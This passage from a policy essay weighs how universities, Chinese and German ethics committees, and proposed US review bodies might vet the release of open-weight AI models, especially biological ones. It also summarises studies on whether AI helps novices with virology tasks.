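The argument for ethics review still holds despite these problems if the university sets up a new committee that borrows from the IRB but leaves out its legal limits. Researchers in medicine, psychology and education are used to explaining a project to outsiders before it starts and changing it if those outsiders find a problem. Universities know how to recruit reviewers, handle conflicts of interest and keep records. This familiarity has drawbacks, since research has found IRBs reaching different decisions on the same study and participants have sued over approvals, but it makes a committee easier to introduce than something like a licensing agency.

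A committee for all disciplines would also avoid having to decide which models count as biological. A university that reviewed only biological models would have to decide whether to include a chemistry model that predicts toxicity, or a general chatbot trained on a lot of virology. It would also miss a face-recognition model that might help a government track dissidents, which is a serious harm outside biology. An ethics committee could consider all of these models, along with those that cause harm without malice, such as a medical model that works badly for some groups of patients.

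An ethics committee will usually know less about any one hazard than a specialist body. A philosopher on the committee may well notice that a tool could help a stalker, but won't be able to tell whether a protein model is good enough to be dangerous. The ethics committee might therefore have to consult the biosafety committee on biological models, so the two approaches can be combined.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

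Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to deal with risks that its IRB couldn't consider. The ESR's designers ran it for a year before writing the 2021 paper about it, so most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in its success.

The ESR has influence because it is attached to grant money. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research across the university, agreed not to release a grant until the researchers had completed the review. Applicants attach a statement to their proposal, about a page long for a small grant. In it they describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain which design decisions will reduce them. Applicants are also asked what will happen when somebody else builds on the work, which is a good question about an open-weight model.

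HAI first judges the proposals on their merits and sends the panel those it would like to fund. At least two panelists read each one, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective, and score their concern from 1 to 5. The first panels drew on nine departments, including computer science, medicine, history and philosophy. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects, then either clears a proposal or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes over several rounds. The panel then recommends for or against funding, and HAI makes the final decision.

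In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six of the large ones and 10 of the 35 small ones (29%) for further discussion, and eventually supported all 41. Even so, on 26 of the 35 small projects a panelist raised an issue that the researchers hadn't mentioned. Misuse was one of the most common subjects. Ten teams brought it up themselves, and panelists raised it on eight projects.

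Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey afterwards. All were willing to repeat the process, although 37% of those who hadn't been through a second round would do so only if they had to. Overall, 58% thought the review had influenced the design of their project. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, however, only four could name something concrete they had changed, including one who had reworked the main research question around privacy, and five didn't think they had changed anything. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few people had applied *because* of the review.

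The most common complaint was that the process gave too little guidance. One medical researcher said that the panel raised issues but didn't help decide whether the positives outweighed the negatives. A committee reviewing a finished model would have to make that judgment itself, because the decision to release the model depends entirely on it.

Two of the first projects show how the panel treated misuse. One team planned to build models that interpret remote-sensing data for sustainability work, and recognized that authoritarian states might use them for mass surveillance. The team argued that such states could already build their own. The panelists pointed out that this was an assumption and suggested further work, but cleared the project without requiring a reply. Another team wanted to detect stress in people at work, a capability that a bad employer could exploit. After meeting with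 one of the panel's chairs, the team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper, and the panel accepted this. Both outcomes seem reasonable for an early proposal, but neither would do much to restrain someone who had downloaded the finished model.

The scheme has lasted and grown, and by November 2024 it had reviewed more than 160 proposals involving over 250 researchers and $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine. NSF had asked for ideas on building ethical and security considerations into its grant reviews. HAI reported a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of its projects, second only to bias at 80%, and warned that misuse is often hard to prevent once a technology has left the laboratory.

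One case in the letter resembles the problem of biological AI models. Researchers proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and while writing their statement they realized that somebody could use it to find poisons. They offered to publicize the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel encouraged them to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the ESR, which began developing a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

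The ESR worked well there. It got the chemists to think about an attacker before they had built anything, and the panel noticed that their first plan was too weak. But publishing the weights would have forced the chemists to give up monitoring, one of their two original safeguards.

The review is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals that closed on 18 August, required a one-page ESR statement and listed the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. HAI expected to make about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each.

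### China's compulsory committees

China has made ethics review of AI research a legal duty. The general rules are in the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology issued with nine other bodies. They took effect on 1 December 2023. Like most ethics rules, they cover research on people and animals, but they also cover other work that might endanger health, the environment or public order. This avoids the main obstacle in the American rules, because a model can need review even if the research involves no human subjects.

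Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that work in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including experts in ethics and law and people from outside the institution. It normally decides within 30 days, and approval requires the votes of two thirds of the members present. It must follow up on approved projects, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end them. Authorities can punish an institution that goes ahead without a required approval.

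In spring 2026 ten government departments added rules specifically for AI, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported. These are also trial measures, dated 20 March and in force from that day. The 2023 measures still cover anything the new ones leave out. The committee for AI work must now include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. An institution with no committee, or with one that isn't able to do the review, has to use an outside service center. Applicants describe their algorithms, data sources, testing methods, intended products and likely users, and provide a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Two or more members can review low-risk projects under a simpler procedure.

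Some projects need a second review by experts whom a ministry or local government appoints. The AI entries on the list are:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilize public opinion or guide social awareness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

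The experts normally check within 30 days whether the first committee followed the rules and reached a reasonable conclusion. Projects on the list also get follow-up reviews at least every six months. AI work is exempt if it already needs registration or approval under other rules, such as those for generative AI services, and must comply with ethics requirements to get it.

The list reflects the Chinese government's priorities. A chatbot with many users could plausibly count as able to mobilize public opinion, while a model that designs viruses doesn't obviously fit any of the AI entries. (The 2023 list has a separate entry for creating new species with a major impact on human health, but that concerns the organism, not the model.) CSET, a Georgetown University research center, translated the 2025 draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*.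 The summary published with the translation describes one aim of the reviews as protecting the Communist Party-led social order. A committee that may consider any harm to society can end up protecting whatever the authorities want it to protect, so a university elsewhere that adopted equally broad rules would need to say more clearly which harms it meant.

Neither set of measures has a separate approval step for publishing weights. But the 2023 measures require applicants to describe how they plan to announce their results, so a committee can learn of a planned release in advance. Researchers must also report changes in risk, and a model that turned out much more capable than expected would seem to qualify. In principle, a committee that objected could halt the project before the weights were published. It is too early to know how often that will happen. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program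 for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that in May the government was only starting a pilot program, in selected provinces, to work out how to carry out AI ethics review.

### Germany's advisory committees

German universities have taken the opposite approach, with committees that cover every field but leave the decision to the researcher. In 2015 Germany's main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, formed a joint committee to encourage institutions to set up committees for ethics in security-relevant research (KEFs, by their German initials). The joint committee now has a mandate until 2030, according to the Leopoldina.

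"Security-relevant" research is work that could produce knowledge, products or technologies that others might misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. It becomes "of concern" if the misuse could be direct and the damage significant. Model weights fit this definition, whereas the American dual-use policies require a biological agent. The committees may also consider the harm from withholding research. Leopoldina's *The Handling of Security-Relevant Research in Germany* points out that a decision not to publish can be ethically problematic if it delays a treatment or a vaccine.

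*Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) reports that at least 122 of these committees or similar bodies advise more than 300 research institutions. From 2016 to 2023, these bodies discussed at least 124 security-relevant cases, or about one each over the eight years, and voted outright against nine of them.

Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert take the surveys as evidence that research of concern is rare in universities, and they may be right. But researchers can bring a committee only the cases they recognize as risky. According to the report, the committees' work is not yet an established, continuous process in many places, and committees can lose the expertise they gain. With so few cases, a committee would struggle to build that expertise in the first place. Whether risky research is rare or often goes unrecognized, the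 numbers suggest that voluntary review puts very little burden on researchers, and that a university shouldn't count on it to catch a team that sees no problem with its own model.

### Whether such a committee could stop a release

One objection to ethics review is that it is only discussion, because a committee can't stop anyone from uploading a file. This is true of the German committees, whose advice researchers are free to ignore. It is partly true of the ESR, which can recommend against a grant but had not done so by the end of its first year, and which reviews projects long before there are any weights to publish.

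An IRB can halt a study, and a Chinese committee can halt an AI project. A committee's power depends on what the university or the government chooses to make conditional on its approval. HAI could, for example, hold back the last part of a grant until the panel had seen the test results and the release plan. This would give the panel a second look at what the model can do, where its first review is weakest because researchers often can't predict a model's abilities at the proposal stage.

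The early review is still worth having, and the interviews suggest that it sometimes changes a project. If a university could hold only one review, an early one would probably do more good for a model like Evo 2, whose main safeguard was the choice of training data, and a late one for a general language model whose abilities are harder to predict.

A committee that can only withhold grant money has no power over projects that don't need a grant. Stanford researchers released Alpaca more than two years after the university's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began, and the model cost so little that they could have paid for it themselves. To cover such projects, a university would have to require review before anyone publishes model weights under its name, much as many universities require IRB approval before researchers approach participants, regardless of who funds the study.

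## The case for a reviewer outside the university

Even a campus committee with real power over releases would belong to the university that wants to publish. A popular open model brings a university citations, students, grants and press coverage, while most of the harm from misuse would fall on people elsewhere. Apertus was a national project for two Swiss universities, and it's hard to imagine a campus panel at either one blocking it in the final week. A scandal would hurt a university too, but the fear of one is probably weaker than the hope of a successful launch, because misuse might come years after the release and be hard to trace to one model.

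The reviewers would also be the developers' colleagues. Biosafety committees and IRBs bar members from reviewing projects in which they have a direct stake, but that rule would still let a professor review a colleague's model a month before their own comes up for review. Even honest reviewers tend to trust people they know.

The shortage of experts may be a better argument than either of these. Few people understand both virology and machine learning, and most universities couldn't staff a committee with them. Pooling the experts would also give them more practice. Germany's campus committees for security-relevant research each discussed about one case in eight years. A national panel that took all 124 cases would have seen about 15 a year, enough to compare them and learn from its mistakes.

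### The federal review body for risky biology

The 2026 policy creates an independent third-party review body (ITPRB) for biology, a single body that is to serve every federal agency that funds life sciences research. It reviews potential DGOF research, which might make a biological agent more dangerous, but not outright DGOF research, which can't get federal money.

The lead scientist, the university and the funding agency all screen a proposal before it reaches the ITPRB. Before applying, the scientist decides whether the work might qualify and, if so, does an initial risk-benefit analysis with the university's institutional review entity (IRE). The funding agency checks the scientist's signed attestation and looks for risky projects that the university missed. If the agency is considering funding a potential DGOF project, it notifies the ITPRB and asks the scientist and the IRE for a full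 risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan.

The ITPRB then considers whether the project, with any changes in the plan, would comply with the ban on DGOF research. It can ask for more information, and intelligence, defense and law enforcement agencies can contribute their own. It should send the funding agency a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. The campus committee still does much of the work, preparing the case beforehand and, if the project is funded, checking at least once a year that the lab is following the plan.

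Agency heads can request a faster review, which the ITPRB must finish within 30 days. They must first consult the White House science office and the national security adviser, and the benefits of the research must exceed its risks. The research must also either be critical to national security, or arise directly from a declared health or agricultural emergency and be necessary for the response.

The U.S. Government lists the expertise the ITPRB needs, including microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, law enforcement, ethics and cybersecurity. Machine learning isn't on the list, although the body can add other fields. The omission matters because a project that combines a model with laboratory work can reach the ITPRB, even though a model alone can't. A cybersecurity expert could judge whether the lab's server would protect the model's weights from theft, but probably not what a thief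 could do with them.

The audit may be the most useful feature to copy. Each year the ITPRB may randomly check up to 25% of negative attestations, in which a scientist declares that a project is *not* DGOF or potential DGOF research. A voluntary system like Germany's has no comparable way to find risky work that the researchers didn't recognize. But the ITPRB could check none and still comply with the rule, and NIH alone makes thousands of new awards a year, so checking even a few percent would be a lot of work. For AI models, the audit would also have to come before release.

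The ITPRB must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. The report would be an improvement if it explained the reasoning behind the recommendations. In *High Risk Research* (January 2026), GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that the health department should tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of such work.

It is unclear whether the ITPRB exists yet. The policy required agencies to set it up within 90 days, by 18 October 2026. Agency guidance was due by 17 November, although another passage allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that projects the agency had flagged as potential DGOF research would stay paused until both the guidance and the review body were in place. By early December there was no clear public sign of a charter, a list of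 members, the NIH guidance or a completed review.

### A board with binding powers

The ITPRB is independent of the universities, but not of the government. The agencies that fund the research set it up, and some of its members are officials. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would go further by creating a separate agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board.

| | ITPRB | Life Sciences Research Security Board |
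|---|---|---|
| Basis | Executive policy, July 2026 | Senate bill S. 854 |
| Members | Officials and subject experts, number not fixed | Nine people from outside government: an executive director, five life scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert |
| Effect of its decisions | A recommendation to the funding agency | Binding on the funding agency |
| Normal deadline | 90 days where practicable | 120 days |
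| Urgent cases | Review within 30 days | The agency may fund the work temporarily if the Board hasn't decided within 15 days |

The Board would decide by majority vote whether an agency could fund a project, and would set the minimum safety and security controls. Agencies would have to tell the Board about every planned life sciences award 30 days in advance, and it could review any award. It could suspend funding for work already under way. Applicants would classify their research under penalty of perjury. The bill authorizes $30 million a year and up to 25 staff besides the director.

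Several provisions are meant to keep the Board independent. The President would appoint the members, but none could have worked for the federal government in the previous three years. No more than four at a time could have past or present ties to certain interested bodies, including the Defense Department and the NIH institute that funds most infectious disease research. The President could remove a member only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and would have to report the grounds to Congress.

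The bill might also cover some AI models. It applies to gain-of-function research and to dual-use research "involving" a high-consequence pathogen, a category that includes Ebola and most influenza A viruses. Its definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics. Training a model on Ebola genomes could plausibly count as dual-use research involving Ebola, whereas the 2026 policy requires research "with a biological agent". The Board would make the final decision on what the definitions mean, and it would have to consider information risks. But like the 2026 policy, the bill works through federal grants, so it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing a model they had trained with other money.

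The bill has support from both parties but has moved slowly. Rand Paul, a Republican, introduced it in March 2025 with Gary Peters, a Democrat. A Senate committee approved it 11 to 2 that July (Herrin, *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*). The same committee had passed the previous Congress's version 8 to 1, but the full Senate never voted on it (Washington Examiner, *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee*, 2025). The current bill went onto the Senate calendar in September 2025, and the legislative record shows no later action as of January 2026 (GovInfo, 2025). It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

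### Who could review academic weights

The United States has had a national panel that considered whether research should be published, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which recommended cutting the methods from the bird flu papers in 2011. It has up to 25 voting members, whose fields include scientific publishing, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. But it takes up questions at the government's request, so a professor couldn't simply send it a finished model.

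Government testing institutes know much more about AI. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. The American center, under an earlier name, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These agreements are mostly with large companies, because those companies build the most capable general models. Like anyone else, the institutes can download an academic model only once it is public.

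Private evaluators have the same bias towards big companies. METR tests what AI agents can do on their own, and SecureBio specializes in biological risks. Both are nonprofits that depend on the developer for access before a release, and the developer can limit what they see, how long they have and sometimes what they publish.

Outside evaluators should find it easier to get access to a university's model than to a company's. A company guards its weights because competitors would like to have them, so it often lets evaluators use a model only through a hosted service. A university that is about to publish its weights has little reason to withhold them from an evaluator. With the weights, an evaluator can fine-tune the model and test how the altered copy behaves, which the safety tests on Apertus couldn't show. But nobody has the job of testing academic models, and there is no money to pay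 for it.

A panel shared by many universities could review model releases. Universities already rely on outside committees for some ethics reviews. The panel could keep a small staff to clear harmless models quickly and bring in specialists for the rest. For a biological model, it would need virologists and machine learning researchers in the same meeting. If several universities had worked on a model, as with Evo 2, one decision could cover them all.

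The panel would need authority and funding. Universities or funders could give it more authority than an advisory body has by forbidding the release of certain models without its approval. Funding is harder, because a panel that charges for each review has a reason to please the universities that pay it, and universities could choose a lenient panel. A flat subscription or a grant from a research funder would reduce that problem. The panel would also need a rule for choosing which models to review, since no panel could test every student project.

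Today, none of these bodies could force a university to accept a refusal. A shared panel seems the best fit for ordinary academic releases, with a government institute helping on the few models that raise national security questions. Some tests for those models might be too sensitive to give to a university.

### Controlling the data instead

A reviewer of a finished model has to work out what it can do and what others could add to it. Biosecurity researchers have proposed an earlier check for biological models, controlling access to the most sensitive pathogen data. They would sort data into tiers, much as NIH sorts laboratories into biosafety levels, and restrict access more tightly at each successive tier.

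The case for an outside reviewer starts with the weakness of Evo 2's main safeguard. Its developers left viral genomes out of the training data, but anyone can download those genomes and train the model on them. Leaving them out would protect much more if they were hard to get.

It's too late to control access to most viral genomes, and trying would be harmful because doctors and vaccine makers need them. New experimental data that link changes in a virus to changes in its behavior are a more promising target. A table showing which of a thousand mutations help a virus escape antibodies, or spread better between animals, gives a model something much closer to instructions than a genome's long string of letters does. Relatively few laboratories can produce such measurements for dangerous pathogens, so there are fewer places to control.

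Under a tiered system, most biological data would stay open. At a middle tier, users might have to prove who they are and describe their project. At the top tier, approved researchers might have to work with the data on a secure server without taking a copy. Parts of this already exist for other reasons. GISAID, the main international database for influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to identify themselves and accept its terms. NIH committees decide who may use sensitive genetic data from patients.

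The check would then come when someone asks for the data, before training. A reviewer would assess a named applicant and a stated purpose, which is closer to what existing committees do than predicting how a set of weights will behave. The check could also cover companies that need the same data, which campus review can't.

Reviewers would still need to consider release, though. A model trained on top-tier data might reveal much of what the data contain, so approval to use the data would have to include limits on publishing the weights. This would be manageable because the limits would apply only to a small group of models identified in advance, and everyone else could publish as before.

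Data controls have other problems. A model might learn to predict the dangerous properties of a virus from open data on related ones. The controls would also slow some vaccine research. They do nothing about voice cloning or face recognition, and little about a chatbot that helps with laboratory technique. They would be weak if other countries published the same data freely. Wendy Barclay, a virologist at Imperial College London, has called for international agreement on guardrails for risky pathogen research, and in *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research* she offers Britain's cautious but open approach as a possible model. Such an agreement could include data, but it would take years to negotiate.

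### How scientists received the 2026 policy

The NIH director gave the policy its strongest official support, presenting it as fulfilling a pledge to bring strong and transparent oversight to the research NIH supports. The U.S. Government promotes it as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones.

Many scientists found the policy unclear. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford, has long wanted tighter controls on risky pathogen work and cautiously supported the 2025 executive order behind the policy. But according to Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch thinks its implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was harsher. She told Reardon that the policy seemed intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" involving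 infectious disease.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were too broad and would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the effort to hold other countries to American standards. But he would rather the government paid for safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting useful work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

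The policy's wording supports Lipsitch's worry. It bans a project with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, while one that "could potentially" have that outcome can go to the ITPRB. It defines "potential" as a non-trivial likelihood but doesn't define a substantial risk. It also allows potential DGOF research after review, but states that a risk mitigation plan is not a plan for carrying out such research. Part of the difficulty comes from a deliberate choice. As Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, the older rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy looks at the possible consequences of the research. This can catch a danger that nobody thought to list, but scientists can't be sure in advance how the policy will classify their work.

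These complaints are mainly about what the policy bans and how it describes the boundary. They show how much an outside reviewer depends on clear rules, but they don't settle whether an outside reviewer is a good idea.

The pause has already shown how long central review can delay research before the review begins. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 would stay paused under the new policy, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is not an obvious candidate for a pandemic. The delay arose because the government stopped the work before it had a reviewer, and a university system could avoid this by setting up its panel first.

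Even a working panel would take time. A 90-day review would have used up nearly a third of the roughly ten months between the first version of Apertus and the next. The panel could save most of that time by starting during training and leaving only the final tests for the end. It should not copy the Senate bill's emergency rule, which lets work begin provisionally if the Board is late, because a release of weights can't be ended the way temporary funding can. If the panel missed its deadline, the developers could give vetted researchers access while they waited.

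Political control is a harder problem. The Executive Office of the President has final clearance over how every agency implements the 2026 policy, and the White House budget office receives scientists' attestations. Many researchers already distrust this kind of influence. In November 2026, the American Institute of Biological Sciences joined 70 other organizations in asking Congress to block a proposed budget office rule and protect NIH grants from political interference (AIBS, 2026). Officials who could stop a university from publishing a dangerous virus model could also be tempted to stop a model used to study police violence or climate damage.

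The Senate bill's limits on removing members may not help much. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss members of several independent agencies with similar protections while their lawsuits continued. A panel that belonged to the universities would be safer from this kind of pressure. A narrow remit would also help protect the panel, which could refuse a release only for a few named harms and would have to publish its reasons.

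Reviewers far from a project may also misunderstand it. A campus biosafety officer can walk into the lab and notice that a careful plan isn't being followed, while a national panel mostly sees documents. Outsiders may be too cautious, since people will blame them for approving a dangerous model but will rarely hear about the useful one they blocked. Distance matters less for AI models than for laboratories, though, because a virologist in another city can test the same model file as one across the corridor. Distance matters more before training, when someone has to talk to the team about which data to use, and a campus committee is probably better placed to do that.

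## The case against required review before release

Review by a biosafety committee, an ethics committee or a national panel would give people other than the developers a say over a release. Opponents of required review think that open weights do a lot of good and that a university model seldom gives an attacker anything new, so they want to leave the decision with the researchers.

### What researchers do with open weights

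A scientist who reports a result from a hosted model depends on the company to keep that version running. If the company changes or retires it, nobody can repeat the experiment. With published weights, another lab can run the same model years later and check whether the result holds.

Researchers also build on each other's weights. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 253 are fine-tuned versions of an existing model. ESM-2, a protein model whose weights Meta published, was the starting point for 58. A lab with a small grant can fine-tune a model because someone else has paid for the expensive training.

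Outside safety research often needs the weights too, including research on safeguards that fine-tuning can't easily remove. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a way to alter a genomic model's weights so that ordinary fine-tuning is less effective at restoring abilities the developers wanted to restrict. Methods like this would weaken one of the main arguments for review if they hold up, and the best way to find out is to let outsiders attack real weights.

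These benefits are a good argument against refusing a release, but a weaker one against a short delay. A two-week check on a model that will be public for ten years would barely affect other labs. A doctoral student could lose more if a competitor publishes first, and a small lab that doesn't know what the reviewers will want might not start the project.

### Academic freedom

Academics expect criticism after they publish, but many distrust a rule that makes them ask permission first. A committee can block a model's release because the model is dangerous, or because it would embarrass a donor or conflict with a senior colleague's views, and the applicant may not be able to tell which. A committee can also delay a release by taking a long time to reply.

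American courts share some of this distrust. They are much less willing to accept a government order that stops publication in advance, known as a prior restraint, than a penalty afterwards. Peter Junger, a law professor, sued over export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs on his website, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Model weights are a harder case because programmers read source code to learn how something works, and nobody reads billions of numbers that way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

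A review panel would probably have to meet a firm deadline, give written reasons and allow appeals. The First Amendment restricts governments, so it applies to a state university's rules but not to those a private university adopts on its own. A private university that required review could still break its own promises of academic freedom.

The objection to required review is stronger against broad ethics review than against a rule limited to a few dangerous biological abilities, although even pathogen rules have delayed ordinary research.

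### Marginal risk

Opponents also argue that most releases add little danger. They judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do with existing models, papers and tools. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock has almost no marginal risk if library books explain it equally well. The NTIA's 2024 report used this test to avoid recommending tighter limits on open models than on other technologies with similar risks.

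For a university's general language model, the main comparison is with the best weights that anyone can already download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored leading open-weight models on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

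Other estimates are somewhat larger. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure may be more accurate. Even by that figure, a criminal can download a model that is less than a year behind the best ones available to the public.

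Apertus is not in that class. Kimi K3, the base for K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, 40 times as many as Apertus (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Somebody who wanted help with fraud would have little reason to choose Apertus, so a committee that blocked it would have protected almost nobody. Few people can run Kimi at home, so a model that runs on a laptop should be compared with other small models, but companies publish plenty of those too.

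An overall score can hide particular abilities, though. Maier reports that Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. A university model built to find and exploit software flaws might therefore add more risk than reviewers would expect from its overall score. The Apertus team was also right to test for propaganda in languages with few speakers, where the alternatives may be worse.

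Marginal risk is also weak as a rule for everyone, because if each developer compares its model only with the last one released, every step can look small while the total danger grows. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found the strongest guardrails in a handful of capable closed models, and warns that these guardrails offer little practical security if people can get a capable open model without them. This buildup of danger is more of a problem for the leading companies than for a university well behind them, whose model doesn't raise the baseline.

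### Why biological models may be an exception

Universities can develop some of the most capable AI models in biology. Epoch AI found that they produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, although companies are more prominent among the most notable ones. The largest training runs for biology use about a hundredth of the computing power of the largest general ones, and good data seem to matter more than computing power. There may be no stronger public model that makes a university's release redundant. Kimi's general score doesn't show whether a specialized model would be better than Kimi at predicting which mutations help a virus escape antibodies.

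These models also lack a chatbot's main safeguard, the ability to refuse a request. A model that completes DNA sequences can't tell what the user intends or turn the user down, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model, such as limits on who gets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological tools as having high misuse potential. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, though a high share isn't surprising because accessibility counted towards the rating.

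AI agents could make a release more dangerous or less important. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an association of AI companies, reports that agents can already choose and operate several biological tools, so people may need less expertise to use a downloaded model. But it warns that agents may increasingly be able to imitate restricted tools using public papers, data and software. If they can, keeping a university's weights private would delay misuse for less time.

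The exception covers only some biological models. About half of the biological models in Epoch AI's database design proteins or small molecules, and a smaller share predict the properties of pathogens. The National Academies noted in 2025 that methods without AI could already predict some of these properties, including transmission rates and antibody escape, so a reviewer would have to ask how much better a new model was than those methods.

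### Federal policy on open weights

The NTIA report is the fullest official statement of the case for waiting. After receiving 332 public comments, the agency concluded in July 2024 that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out a future need to do so. It advised the government to collect evidence, track how quickly open models caught up with closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. The agency acknowledged that the evidence for a restriction might arrive only after somebody had built or released the dangerous model.

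The agency wrote the report under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models. The private testing framework of August 2026 reportedly continues in that direction. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that the framework excludes American open-weight models and requests only closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities. An open-weight model could still face review later if its abilities jumped. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also reports the exemption.

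On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing lower AI costs among the benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Given the federal exemption, a campus that required review of every model would probably be stricter with its researchers than the government is with American companies that publish the weights of far more capable models.

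### The dispute over AI and biological weapons

Some researchers doubt that AI has raised the risk of a biological attack much. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence on chatbots that might help someone plan an attack and on biological tools that might help design a worse pathogen. They compared four chatbot studies. The study with the clearest warning of danger had no control group using only the internet. Two others, with 45 and 100 participants, had such a group and found no statistically significant benefit from AI. The fourth reported a minor benefit but gave too little detail to judge it.

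Peppin and colleagues also argued that information is only an early step, since an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. A few of them worked at Cohere and Mistral, which both publish model weights, but most did not. They did not dismiss the danger, but described it as a future risk and recommended concentrating on models made for biology. That advice supports the exception for biological models more than exempting every release from review.

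A much larger experiment seemed at first to confirm their doubts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

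People with AI did get further through most of the steps. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The results therefore make a huge effect unlikely for those models, but are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to a substantial benefit.

Those models are now well over a year old, and their bad advice explains part of the result. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and lab notebooks. At one stage, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 joined them successfully, which made hands-on skill look like the main barrier. But many had also requested wrong pieces, and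 only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had an expert comparison.

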